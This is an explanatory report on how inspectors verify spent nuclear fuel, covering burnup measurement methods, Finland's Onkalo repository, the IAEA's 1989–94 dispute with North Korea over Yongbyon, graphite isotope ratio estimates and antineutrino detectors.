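Pebble-bed reactors need frequent burnup measurements because each fuel ball passes through the core several times. *Burnup Measurement using Bent Crystal Diffraction Spectrometers for Pebble Bed Reactors* (2025) proposes using a curved crystal to direct only a narrow band of gamma-ray energies to the detector. This could isolate the signal from neptunium-239, the short-lived parent of plutonium-239, and so measure plutonium production more directly, but only in fuel that has just left the core. The method performed well in calculations with synthetic measurements but still needs to be tested on real fuel.

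### Neutrons and the Fork detector

In its first year out of the core, a light-water fuel assembly emits about a billion neutrons per second, according to *Full background decomposition of the CONUS experiment* (2021). Most come from the spontaneous fission of curium-244. The experiment was in a room beneath a spent fuel pool that could hold 133 assemblies directly overhead, but the physicists calculated that fewer than one neutron per square centimetre would reach the room each day through the water, steel and concrete. Inspectors therefore have to place a detector close to the fuel to count these neutrons.

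Curium-244 forms through a long series of neutron captures that begins with uranium-238. Neutron output therefore rises roughly as the fourth power of burnup at normal levels, so doubling the burnup multiplies the neutrons by about 16. An 8% error in the neutron count changes the estimated burnup by only about 2%. As with the caesium ratio, the inspector needs to know the initial enrichment. Curium-244 has a half-life of about 18 years, so an error of one year in the cooling time changes the expected count by about 4%.

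The Fork detector has two arms that fit around a fuel assembly under water. It counts neutrons and measures total gamma radiation, without sorting the gamma rays by energy. Inspectors can estimate burnup from the neutron count and use the gamma reading to check whether the declared burnup and cooling time are consistent with each other.

The accuracy of a burnup measurement depends partly on how well the detector readings can be predicted. *Analysis of PNAR Spent Fuel Safeguards Measurements* describes using the ORIGEN software to predict readings for 23 boiling-water reactor fuel assemblies in Finland. The instrument in that study also measured neutron and gamma output, much as a Fork detector does.

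Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2019 that safeguards inspectors at most reactors rarely used gamma spectroscopy or neutron counting to examine the contents of spent fuel. Fuel in a storage pool could therefore pass inspection with its declared burnup almost untested.

Inspectors have a better opportunity to verify the fuel when the operator loads it into a dry storage cask. They check the contents then and seal the cask. *The use of CEvNS to monitor spent nuclear fuel* (2021) reports that no conventional gamma or neutron method had proved satisfactory for verifying a closed cask. If inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, the remaining option is to return the cask to a pool and reopen it. Researchers have studied antineutrino detectors as an alternative because shielding does not stop antineutrinos.

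### Checking a false declaration

Suppose an operator declares that an assembly from a pressurised-water reactor reached the normal burnup of 33,000 MWd/t and has cooled for five years, but actually removed it after one of its three cycles, at about 11,000 MWd/t. The table scales each reading so that the value expected from the declaration is 100. The last column shows normal burnup followed by much longer cooling, which could also explain a weak caesium-137 signal.

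| Reading | 33,000 MWd/t, cooled 5 years (declared) | 11,000 MWd/t, cooled 5 years | 33,000 MWd/t, cooled 53 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 activity | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| Caesium-134 to caesium-137 ratio | 100 | 33 | Practically 0 |
| Neutron output | 100 | 1–2 | 16 |

These approximate values are for fuel of the same mass and initial enrichment, and are calculated from the half-lives and burnup relationships above. The caesium-137 reading would show that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the error was in the burnup or the cooling time. Either of the other readings would show which it was.

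The assembly would have the right serial number, the item count would be correct, and a Cerenkov viewer would probably show an acceptable glow. To detect the problem, inspectors would need to measure the assembly's radiation or find an inconsistency in the refuelling records.

A smaller misstatement is harder to detect. If the true burnup were 30,000 MWd/t instead of 33,000, the caesium-137 activity would be 9% below the expected value, which might be within the error of a hurried measurement. The neutron output would be about 32% below the expected value, but an inspector would have to rule out an unusual irradiation history or a wrong figure for initial enrichment before attributing the difference to burnup. Verifying the enrichment of the fresh fuel makes the later neutron measurement more useful because it rules out the second of these explanations.

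If the operator had declared the early discharge truthfully, all the readings would agree with the declaration.

### Finding missing rods

Safeguards specialists distinguish a gross defect, in which all or most of an item's declared material is missing, from a partial defect, in which only some is missing. A gross defect is fairly easy to find. A dummy made of ordinary steel has no fission products, so it should not glow like spent fuel or emit caesium-137's gamma rays.

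A few missing rods barely change an assembly's total radiation. Removing one rod from an assembly of 96 reduces the caesium by about 1%, and the radiation outside falls by even less if the rod was near the centre, where the surrounding fuel absorbs most of its gamma rays. In *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography*, Virta, Backholm and colleagues (2020) tested a technique that examines each rod position. They say that other established methods, such as the Fork detector, can detect only a gross deviation of material.

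Passive gamma emission tomography (PGET) produces a cross-sectional image of a fuel assembly from the gamma rays that the fuel emits. The operator lowers the assembly through the centre of a ring that contains two banks of gamma detectors. Each detector is behind a narrow slot that admits gamma rays from only a thin strip of the assembly. The banks rotate around the fuel, and in most of the reported Finnish measurements they recorded for 0.8 seconds at each of 360 angles, or just under five minutes in all.

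A computer then has to reconstruct the cross-section. A weak signal from the centre could mean that a rod is missing, or that the rods around it have absorbed its radiation. The software therefore solves for two maps at once, one of gamma emission and one of absorption. At each angle:

**detector reading = sum over the strip of (emission at each point × fraction that escapes through the material in its path)**

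The software starts with trial maps, calculates the readings they would produce, and adjusts the maps until those readings fit the measurements. It takes the possible rod positions from the assembly type but does not assume that each contains a rod. A classification program then compares each position's emission with that of its neighbours, allowing for its distance from the centre.

Virta and colleagues measured 78 assemblies at Finland's two nuclear power plants between 2017 and 2020. Eight had one to three missing rods, which the program identified correctly in every case. When the team measured one assembly 1.5 metres higher, above the ends of its shortened rods, the program correctly classified those rods' positions as empty. In rare cases, it reported that a rod was missing when it was present.

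This is strong evidence that the method works on real fuel, but eight assemblies are too few to establish a detection rate. Eight successes in eight trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The four assemblies with missing rods that the paper describes in detail had cooled for less than nine years. Older fuel has fewer useful gamma emitters, so the method may not work as well on fuel that has cooled for several decades.

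PGET also measures differences within an assembly better than it measures the assembly's overall burnup. In one test, the image revealed two rods that had spent only two of the usual four cycles in the core. If an operator had removed a whole assembly after two cycles, all its rods would emit similarly weak gamma radiation, and comparing neighbouring rods would not reveal the early removal. Inspectors would need a calibrated gamma or neutron measurement to detect it.

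Heikkilä, Heikkinen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model-Based Iteration for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography*, sped up image reconstruction by adding a learned correction to each step of the existing algorithm, which normally needs 10 to 20 steps. In tests on simulated and real Finnish measurements, the new method produced images of the same quality in about a third as many steps. The team trained it on simulated assemblies because real training data rarely include missing or replaced rods. They also added a condition to stop the learned correction from performing worse than the conventional method.

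In *Singular Stability Estimates for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Heikkilä, Helin and colleagues (2026) analyze mathematically when a set of readings can correspond to only one combination of emission and absorption. They derive formulas for recovering both values for each rod from complete data in certain regular layouts. Their error estimates assume that every rod position emits some gamma radiation, so they do not guarantee that the method will find an empty position or a non-radioactive dummy.

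### When a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel, and inspectors can sample the solution. Unlike the methods above, this analysis is destructive. A laboratory measures the isotopes in the sample with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. If inspectors also know the concentration of plutonium and the volume of solution in the tank, they can calculate the total mass of plutonium without relying on the reactor operator's calculation, and find out whether that calculation was consistently too high or too low.

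The isotopic composition of the plutonium also provides a direct check on burnup. Plutonium from light-water reactor fuel discharged after one cycle contains about 14% plutonium-240, compared with about 24% in fuel at normal burnup. Plutonium-240 decays too slowly for a few years of storage to obscure this difference.

Mixing assemblies in one tank weakens the check. If a quarter of the plutonium came from one-cycle fuel and the rest from normal fuel, about 21.5% of the plutonium in the solution would be plutonium-240. An inspector could notice the difference from the 24% in normal fuel, but could not tell from the sample alone which assembly caused it.

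This analysis also comes late, because fuel normally cools for years before reprocessing. It can correct the plutonium accounts but cannot give warning soon enough to meet the old three-month timeliness goal. It also cannot detect an assembly that never reaches the plant, and fuel that goes straight to permanent disposal never undergoes it.

### Fuel for Finland's Onkalo repository

Finland plans to bury all its spent fuel at Onkalo, a repository more than 400 metres underground near the Olkiluoto nuclear power plant. Once the fuel is buried, inspectors will have practically no access to it, so they have to verify every assembly beforehand. *NDA Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal* describes a plan for the IAEA, the European Commission and Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, to share one set of instruments and the results. They will start with fuel from the boiling-water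 reactors Olkiluoto 1 and 2, measuring it in the storage pool before transport.

The plan combines PGET with passive neutron albedo reactivity (PNAR), which tests whether the fuel still contains material that slow neutrons can split. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Some neutrons leave the assembly, slow down in the surrounding water and plastic, and return to cause more fissions. The instrument counts the resulting fast neutrons, then counts again with a cadmium shield moved into place to absorb most of the returning slow neutrons. The PNAR ratio is the first count divided by the second.

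In theory, material in which no further fissions occur would give a PNAR ratio of 0.97. Most of the Finnish assemblies measured between 2019 and 2023 gave between 1.03 and 1.05, whatever their initial enrichment. Rimppi and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the operators' efforts to use their fuel as fully as safety allows. An assembly removed from the core early should contain more fissile material and so give a higher ratio, which would make PNAR a useful addition to PGET.

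For now, the PNAR ratio is better evidence that an assembly contains fissile material than of how much remains or of a particular burnup. In the slides for the same talk, Rimppi (2025) described it as easy to tell whether fissile material was present but harder to determine the amount. Cooling time, fuel design and an assembly's position in the core can all affect the ratio, and there were few measurements to help separate these effects.

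By October 2025, the Finnish campaigns had covered 155 assemblies, with burnups from 5,700 to 56,000 MWd/t and cooling times from 1.9 to 42 years. Fuel for disposal will have cooled for at least 20 years, so the tests now include fuel as old as most of what inspectors will encounter. At that age, PGET relies mainly on caesium-137, though europium-154 also gave promising images of some assemblies cooled for 20 years.

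If inspectors lose continuity of knowledge during transport, they can repeat the PGET measurement at the encapsulation plant, where machines seal the fuel in copper canisters. PGET also works in air, but the present PNAR instrument relies partly on water to return neutrons to the fuel, so inspectors would have to use a Fork detector instead or adapt the PNAR instrument by adding plastic. Repeat measurements may be especially relevant to fuel from the Loviisa plant, which has a much longer journey to Onkalo.

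Rimppi reported in October 2025 that the measurement methods were ready and most of the safeguards equipment was in place. Disposal was then due to begin in 2026, but Martikka's *National Statement of Finland* (May 2026) gave 2027 as the expected start for the encapsulation plant. STUK found in August that the facility met the safety requirements for an operating licence, but said in *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) that operations would need a separate decision.

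The government granted the licence in October, as ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reported. Posiva, the company that will run the repository, still had to complete commissioning and tests, and gave no date for the first disposal.

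## Reconstructing a reactor's past: North Korea, 1989 to 1994

The IAEA wanted burnup measurements at Yongbyon in North Korea because it doubted the operator's records and had not been there when the operator compiled them, whereas the fuel that inspectors will measure in Finland has good records. The Yongbyon reactor generates about 5 megawatts of electricity from roughly 20 megawatts of heat. Like Britain's Magnox stations, it burns natural uranium, with gas to cool the fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons. Its core contains about 8,000 fuel rods with some 50 tonnes of uranium.

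North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and started the reactor the following year. The treaty allowed 18 months for a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's entered into force only on 10 April 1992. By then the reactor had run without inspectors for about six years, interrupted by a 70-day shutdown in 1989. The shutdown was long enough to unload between half and all of the core, according to *Antineutrino Reactor Safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2015), a study of what antineutrino detectors might have revealed.

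### Plutonium and waste that did not match

In its initial report to the IAEA on 4 May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel only once, in 1990, using damaged rods it had removed during the 1989 shutdown. It declared about 90 grams, or roughly 1% of the 8.8 kg that Christensen and colleagues calculate for the whole core at that time. North Korea had done the work at a nearly finished reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

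Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. Reprocessing separates chemical elements but not isotopes, so plutonium left in the waste should have the same isotopic mix as the separated plutonium. That mix should also fit the burnup of the declared rods. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

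Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" when he briefed the Security Council in April 1993. According to the text of his briefing (IAEA, 1993), the waste indicated undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium indicated waste that the inspectors had not seen.

Inspectors can also estimate when someone separated a sample of plutonium. Reprocessing removes the americium-241 that has built up in the fuel, and more then forms as plutonium-241 decays. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, 9% within two years and 14% within three. Christensen and colleagues report that the IAEA's sampling indicated at least three reprocessing campaigns in North Korea, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If there had been only one, all the samples should have had the same age.

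These results gave the agency good reason to think the declaration was incomplete, but they did not show how much plutonium was missing, because an isotopic ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Blix told the Council that the analysis could not distinguish between grams and kilograms. Outside estimates went as high as 14 kg.

The waste could have narrowed the range. Blix said a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. By that measure, the declared 90 grams would have produced about 18 cubic metres, and a full core nearly 1,800.

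Satellite pictures supplied by another party suggested two places to look. One was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. In September 1992, IAEA officials had seen a single storey in this building, containing military equipment, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. The other was what looked like a waste store, which North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

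On 9 February 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, a step it had never taken at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but inspectors still did not get into either site.

### Why burnup has to be mapped

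The best remaining evidence was the fuel in the reactor. If it was the original core, as North Korea said, the operator could not have removed a whole core in 1989. But the core's average burnup could not show whether it was the original, because Christensen and colleagues found that a replacement core could have had the same average.

If North Korea replaced the reactor's first core during the 1989 shutdown, the new core could have caught up with the old one's expected burnup before inspectors arrived. The first core had reached an average burnup of about 178 MWd/t by the shutdown, so a fresh 50-tonne core would have started 178 × 50 = 8,900 megawatt-days behind. North Korea declared that the reactor had then run at about 8 megawatts of heat. At 18 megawatts, a fresh core would have gained 10 megawatt-days each day and caught up in 890 days. Nearly three years passed between the shutdown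 and the first inspection. From then on, burnup and power were nearly identical in the one-core and two-core accounts.

The IAEA therefore wanted to know how burnup varied across the core. Few details of the plan are public, so *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013), a longer version of the same study, reconstructs it from interviews with specialists.

In an undisturbed core, burnup falls smoothly from the centre outwards, because the outer rods receive fewer neutrons. If the operator replaces a rod, the new one will have a lower burnup than its neighbours. According to the declared history, the core's average burnup had reached 648 MWd/t by 1994, but a rod inserted in 1989 would have missed the first 178 MWd/t, making its burnup about 27% lower. A Los Alamos specialist told the researchers that caesium-137 measurements could determine a rod's burnup to better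 than 5% with good calibration data, so the difference should have been easy to detect.

| What the operator replaced in 1989 | Pattern of burnup in 1994 |
|---|---|
| A few hundred damaged rods, as declared | Smooth, with dips where the operator replaced rods |
| A large part of the core | Dips or steps at many more positions |
| The whole core | Smooth, with no dips even where the operator claimed to have replaced damaged rods |

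An entirely new core would thus look much like an untouched one. The missing dips would be evidence of a full replacement only because North Korea had said that it replaced some rods.

Inspectors planned to measure about 300 of the 8,000 rods. If the operator had replaced 300 rods, a random sample of 300 would include about 11 replacements, and the chance of including none would be around 1 in 100,000. Inspectors would also need to know which channel each rod came from and its height in the channel.

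Burnup measurements lose most of their value without the rods' positions in the core. Suppose that original rods at the centre reached 900 MWd/t. A rod inserted there in 1989 would have reached about 650. It would stand out beside its neighbours, but in a basket of mixed rods it would look like an original rod from farther out. Even measuring all 8,000 rods would show only how many had each burnup, and better detectors could not recover the rods' positions.

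### The unloading of 1994

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the agency told North Korea in February 1993 that inspectors would have to select, segregate and secure certain fuel rods during the next refuelling so that they could measure them later. On 19 April 1994, North Korea gave notice that it would refuel "at an early date". On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had already started refuelling.

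The IAEA asked North Korea to stop unloading until the measures were in place, but North Korea refused. Talks from 25 to 27 May failed, and the agency warned that at the current pace the chance to preserve the evidence would be gone within days. It then offered three ways to preserve it while unloading continued, and said it knew of no technical or safety reason to reject them. Early in June, Blix reported that the chance had been lost, and that this had "seriously eroded" the agency's ability to check whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium.

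North Korea disputed this. Its own proposal, which the IAEA later circulated, would have kept the stored rods and the route to the pool under the agency's surveillance, with two cameras monitoring the core and the refuelling machine. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea said that its proposal kept it possible to measure the rods later, and complained that the agency had not given a technical reply. The IAEA answered that the method would not show whether the fuel was the first core or whether anyone had diverted material in earlier years.

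The disagreement was about the rods' positions in the core. Surveillance of the pool can show that no rod has left, but a later measurement also requires a record of where each rod had been. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* describes workers intentionally dumping the rods into large baskets in no order. Christensen and colleagues also think the operators destroyed the information deliberately. The IAEA's 1994 report gives no motive, but an innocent misunderstanding is hard to believe because the agency had explained the requirement more than a year earlier.

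The agency kept track of the discharged fuel, and later in 1994 its inspectors were reasonably confident that nobody had diverted any of it. But their continuity of knowledge for the fuel now in the pool began too late for them to determine what had happened in 1989.

### Estimating lifetime production from graphite

The graphite offered another source of evidence. An operator can replace all the fuel in a reactor like Yongbyon's, but the graphite around it normally stays for the reactor's lifetime and absorbs neutrons from every core. In 1993, the physicist Steve Fetter proposed using the graphite to check declarations of past plutonium production. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) then developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method.

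Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly absorbs any. The ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 therefore falls as the exposure grows:

**measured ratio = natural ratio × e^(−sF)**

F is the neutron exposure at the point where the sample came from, and s reflects how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. If the ratio has fallen to half its natural value, sF is about 0.69. Titanium-48 turns into titanium-49 more slowly, so it is more useful for large exposures.

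Inspectors would drill samples from a few hundred points and measure the isotopes with a mass spectrometer. A computer model of the reactor would then estimate the exposure throughout the core and how much plutonium the fuel must have produced. Contamination with ordinary boron makes a sample's exposure look too low. PNNL's primer, *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, explains that the technique does not need a detailed operating history, though having one reduces the uncertainty.

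PNNL tested the method at Trawsfynydd, a Magnox station in Wales. Bruce Reid and colleagues wrote the report, *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, without knowing how much plutonium the operator had declared. Christensen and colleagues put the method's accuracy at 1 to 5%. *Nuclear Archaeology* (2014) gives a standard error below 2% for graphite reactors whose characteristics are well known. The blind test is good evidence for the method, but the operator was cooperating. A less complete description of the reactor would make the estimate less certain. *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium* (2006), by Patrick Heasler and colleagues, addresses how to combine the graphite measurements with computer models.

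At Yongbyon in 1994, even a 5% error would have been small enough for inspectors to tell whether there had been an earlier core. Christensen and colleagues calculate that the fuel unloaded that year contained 27.7 kg of plutonium. An earlier core with 8.8 kg would have brought the total to 36.5 kg, and 5% of that is 1.8 kg. The method also would not have depended on North Korea's statements about damaged rods, as the rod measurements did. If there had been two cores, the graphite would have received about 27% more neutrons regardless of those statements. But the idea was only a year old, and PNNL did not report on Trawsfynydd until 1997.

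The graphite could still help, although each later load of fuel makes the estimate less precise. By the study's figures, the next two loads together contained about 27 kg of plutonium. Including them raises the total for the two-core account to about 63 kg, so a 5% error would be more than 3 kg. Inspectors would also need access to the reactor and permission to drill into it. In a September 2022 report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA said it had been unable to visit Yongbyon since April 2009.

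### The antineutrino simulation

Christensen and colleagues chose the North Korean case because critics could dismiss an invented safeguards failure as contrived to make antineutrino detectors look useful. The number and energies of a reactor's antineutrinos depend on its power and fuel. The researchers simulated what detectors would have recorded with and without a second core, then compared the results.

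The simulation study assumed that North Korea had replaced the entire core in 1989, and cited the country's 2008 declaration of 30 kg of plutonium as apparent support. The declaration is weak evidence because, by the study's own figures, the 1994 fuel contained 27.7 kg and the next load 14.6 kg, so North Korea could have accumulated 30 kg without removing a core in 1989. The simulation is better read as a test of whether detectors would have revealed a second core if there was one.

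Each simulated detector contained five tonnes of organic scintillator, a material that gives off light when a particle deposits energy in it. The calculation assumed that the detector registered every antineutrino interaction. A real detector that was 50% efficient would need about ten tonnes of scintillator to record as many events, and would still fit in a standard shipping container. At 20 metres from the Yongbyon core, outside the building, it would record about 95,000 events a year.

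The results below do not account for false events caused by cosmic rays and natural radioactivity. Sigma (σ) is the expected size of random variation. A 2σ result corresponds to 95% confidence. Chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 3.2σ about once in 700 tries.

| Detector position | Assumed start | Result if there was a second core |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m from the reactor | May 1992 | Confirms the declared burnup to within 15%, but cannot tell the two accounts apart |
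| 20 m from the reactor | Start-up in 1986 | About 4σ, if the record is continuous |
| At the IRT research reactor, 1.2 km away | 1978 | 3.2σ |
| At the reprocessing plant, 25 m from the waste | November 1992 | 2σ after about 55 days |
| At the suspected waste site, 25 m from the waste | November 1992 | 2σ after about four months, if the waste is there |
| Outside Building 500, 80 m from the waste | November 1992 | At least ten years for 2σ, even if the waste is there |

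The detector in the first row would have been installed only after the replacement core's burnup had caught up. If it had been running since 1986, it would have recorded any increase in power above the declared level. At the declared power, the new core's burnup would have remained 178 MWd/t behind. The uncertainty in the first core's plutonium would then have been 2.1 kg, about a quarter of the 8.8 kg it contained.

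The IRT was a Soviet-supplied research reactor that had been under IAEA safeguards since 1977. During the about 100 days a year when it was shut down, a detector beside it could have picked up antineutrinos from the larger reactor. Two such periods fell between the larger reactor's 1989 shutdown and the first inspection. During them, the larger reactor would have produced 8 megawatts of heat in the one-core account and up to 18 in the two-core account.

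The other detectors were meant to find waste from the first core. Strontium-90, ruthenium-106 and cerium-144 remain in reprocessing waste, and their decay chains produce detectable antineutrinos for years. Christensen and colleagues placed all the waste at the reprocessing plant in their simulation, so the detectors at the suspected waste site and at Building 500, a military building, would have found nothing. Finding nothing at Building 500 would have meant little, because the detector was too far away to detect waste there.

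The 2013 version of the study puts the chance of a false finding at 1 in 1,900 for the IRT detector and 1 in 1,000,000 for the detector at the reprocessing plant. The 2015 version omits both figures but still reports "very high confidence" that there was a separate first core. Based on the IRT data, it gives 12-in-13 confidence that North Korea had enough plutonium for one bomb, assuming that a bomb needs 4 kg. With the waste and reactor data added, it puts the chance of enough for two or more at 56%.

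### Backgrounds and access

These confidence levels depend on very few events. Christensen and colleagues give a rate of about 5,000 events a year per megawatt at 20 metres, and the rate falls with the square of the distance. Over 200 days, the detector at the IRT would have recorded about six antineutrinos from the other reactor if that reactor ran at 8 megawatts, or 14 at 18 megawatts. A detector at the reprocessing plant would have recorded about nine events in a year from the waste and 12 from the reactor.

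Cosmic rays striking a detector and its surroundings can produce signals that look like antineutrinos. Physicists usually put detectors underground to reduce this background, but the simulated detectors stood at the surface. The study estimates that in the IRT and waste measurements, the background would have been several hundred to several thousand times larger than the signal. If the detector at the IRT recorded 10,000 false events, random variation would typically change that number by about 100, which would hide a difference of eight.

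Measuring the waste would also have been difficult because its antineutrinos have low energies. The detector would have had to count nearly all events close to its lower energy limit, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge might conflict with efforts to reject background. They add that detectors with the necessary background rejection did not exist in the 1990s or when they wrote. Ten to 20 metres of water above the detector, or an equivalent thickness of other material, would have helped but would not have been enough on its own.

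Detection would have been much easier with the detector 20 metres from the reactor, where the signal would have been several times larger than the background. But the detector would have had to be running before the second core caught up to reveal that core. The difference in power would have disappeared by the first inspection in 1992.

Christensen and colleagues say that all their detector positions match the physical access inspectors actually had. This is plausible for the IRT and for the outside of the larger reactor after May 1992. It is less plausible for the detector above the centre of the suspected waste site, which appears to have been the landscaped site that North Korea never let the IAEA inspect. The detector outside the fence of Building 500 is more realistic, but it was the least useful.

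Even at the reprocessing plant, a detector would have had to run for a year from November 1992. The IAEA reported that surveillance there did not operate for periods between February 1993 and March 1994, and that inspectors found broken seals. They carried out no inspections in North Korea between September 1993 and March 1994. An antineutrino detector can stand outside a building, but it needs electricity and maintenance, and the operator can switch off the power or keep technicians away.

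The IAEA would have needed a safeguards agreement years earlier to put a detector beside the reactor in time. With an agreement in force by 1989, it could also have put an ordinary camera in the reactor hall and recorded the refuelling directly.

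## How antineutrinos carry information about a reactor core

Christensen and colleagues simulated detectors for North Korea that would have recorded the number and energies of the antineutrinos from a reactor. An inspector can use these measurements to estimate the reactor's power and fuel composition from outside the building, although different combinations of power and fuel can produce the same count.

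### From fission to a double signal

Fission produces antineutrinos indirectly, through the beta decay of its fragments. A nucleus usually splits into two fragments with too many neutrons to be stable, and each goes through about three beta decays. Every beta decay emits one antineutrino, so a fission leads to about six. A reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW emits more than 5 × 10²⁰ antineutrinos each second.

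Most of these decays happen within about a minute of the fission, whereas a reactor's power and fuel change over hours or days. The rate of antineutrino emission therefore closely follows the fission rate.

Most detectors rely on inverse beta decay, in which an antineutrino strikes a proton and produces a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of an electron. The neutron and positron together have more mass than the proton, and the antineutrino has to supply the difference:

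**threshold energy = (neutron mass − proton mass + positron mass) × c² ≈ 1.8 MeV**

Here c is the speed of light, and 1 MeV is a million electronvolts. *Reactors as a source of antineutrinos* (Bernstein, Bowden and Erickson, 2016) gives an average of 1.92 antineutrinos above this threshold per fission of uranium-235, so about two-thirds of the six are undetectable by this method. Roughly one in 10¹⁸ of all the reactor antineutrinos that pass through a 5-tonne detector reacts in it.

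Detectors usually use organic scintillator, which is rich in hydrogen and so contains many free protons. The positron stops almost at once and annihilates with an electron, producing light that forms the prompt signal. The brightness of this light gives the antineutrino's energy, because the positron receives nearly all of that energy.

The neutron slows down in collisions until a nucleus captures it, typically 10 to 200 microseconds later and 5 to 15 cm away. Designers often add gadolinium, which captures neutrons readily and then emits gamma rays with a total energy of about 8 MeV. Gamma rays from natural radioactivity rarely exceed 2.6 MeV, so this delayed signal is easy to recognise.

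Requiring both signals removes most of the background. Suppose natural radioactivity produces ten positron-like signals and one neutron-like signal in a detector every second. The positron-like signals alone would amount to 864,000 false events a day. If the software accepts only pairs less than 200 microseconds apart, unrelated signals pair up by chance 10 × 1 × 0.0002 = 0.002 times a second, or about 170 times a day. The software rejects most of these pairs by also requiring the two signals to be close together in space.

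Cosmic rays cause more trouble because they can knock fast neutrons out of nearby material. Such a neutron can strike a proton in the scintillator, producing a flash of light like a positron's, and then be captured by a nucleus, just as in a real antineutrino event. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, in *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors*, estimated about 140 of these false pairs a day for a one-tonne detector under two metres of concrete, or 5% of the antineutrino signal they expected. Inspectors can measure this background while the reactor is shut down. At a plant with several reactors, they also have to allow for antineutrinos from the other cores. An identical reactor 100 metres away would add 4% to the count of a detector 20 metres from the core it monitors.

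### The count rate

The expected number of events is:

**N = (ε × H × t ÷ 4πL²) × (P ÷ Σ fₖEₖ) × Σ fₖyₖ**

- N is the number of events the detector registers in time t.
- ε is the detector's efficiency, the share of reactions it registers.
- H is the number of hydrogen nuclei in the scintillator.
- L is the distance from the core.
- P is the reactor's thermal power.
- fₖ is the fission fraction of isotope k, its share of all the fissions in the core.
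- Eₖ is the heat that one fission of isotope k releases.
- yₖ is the detectable yield of isotope k, the number of antineutrinos per fission multiplied by the average chance that one reacts with a proton. Physicists express that chance as an area, so the yield is in square centimetres per fission.

Each Σ is a sum over the isotopes in the fuel. Dividing the power by the average heat per fission gives the number of fissions per second. The formula ignores antineutrinos that change into types the detector cannot register, because the effect is small over tens of metres.

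Christensen and colleagues give a figure of about 5,000 events a year per thermal megawatt for an ideal 5-tonne detector 20 metres from the core. At 3,000 MW, that comes to 15 million events a year, or 41,000 a day. Scaling their figure to one tonne of scintillator 24 metres from a 3,400 MW reactor gives about 6,500 events a day, close to the 6,850 that Bernstein, Wang and colleagues calculated separately for that arrangement.

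The random variation in a count is about its square root. For one day's count of 41,000 events that is 203, or 0.5%, and over 30 days it falls below 0.1%. Few safeguards measurements are as precise, but the inspector also has to know what count to expect. A 1% error in the reactor's power or the detector's efficiency changes the expected count by 1%, as does a 10 cm error in a distance of 20 metres between them. Counting for longer does not reduce any of these errors.

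The Daya Bay experiment in China, which recorded antineutrinos from six commercial reactor cores from 2011 to 2020, shows how large systematic errors are in practice. *Comprehensive Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Spectrum and Flux at Daya Bay* (An, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4.7 million events from the experiment's near detectors. Random variation contributed less than 5% of the total uncertainty. The detectors contributed an error of 1.2% and the reactors' thermal power 0.5%. Theoretical predictions of the antineutrino yield have errors of 2.4% or more. An inspector with equally good equipment who relied on such a prediction would have a combined error of about 2.7%, more than five times the random variation in a single day's count.

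Comparing an antineutrino count with an earlier one from the same detector at the same reactor removes much of the uncertainty in interpreting it. The detector's distance from the core and its efficiency cancel if they have not changed, and so does most of the error in the predicted yield. The comparison shows only changes, so the inspector still needs to know the fuel composition and power at the start.

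### Why plutonium lowers the count

As plutonium builds up in uranium fuel, it accounts for a growing share of the fissions. The table gives the average fission fractions at Daya Bay and the approximate relative yields that Christensen and colleagues calculated.

| Isotope | Share of fissions | Detectable yield relative to uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 56.4% | 1 |
| Uranium-238 | 7.6% | 1.5 |
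| Plutonium-239 | 30.4% | 0.65 |
| Plutonium-241 | 5.6% | 0.9 |

An and colleagues measured yields of 6.16 × 10⁻⁴³ cm² per fission for uranium-235 and 4.16 × 10⁻⁴³ cm² per fission for plutonium-239, so a uranium-235 fission gives about 50% more detectable antineutrinos. This is partly because plutonium-239 produces only 1.45 antineutrinos above the threshold per fission, compared with 1.92 for uranium-235. The antineutrinos from plutonium-239 also have less energy on average, which makes them less likely to react. A plutonium-239 fission also releases about 4% more heat, so the reactor needs fewer fissions for the same power.

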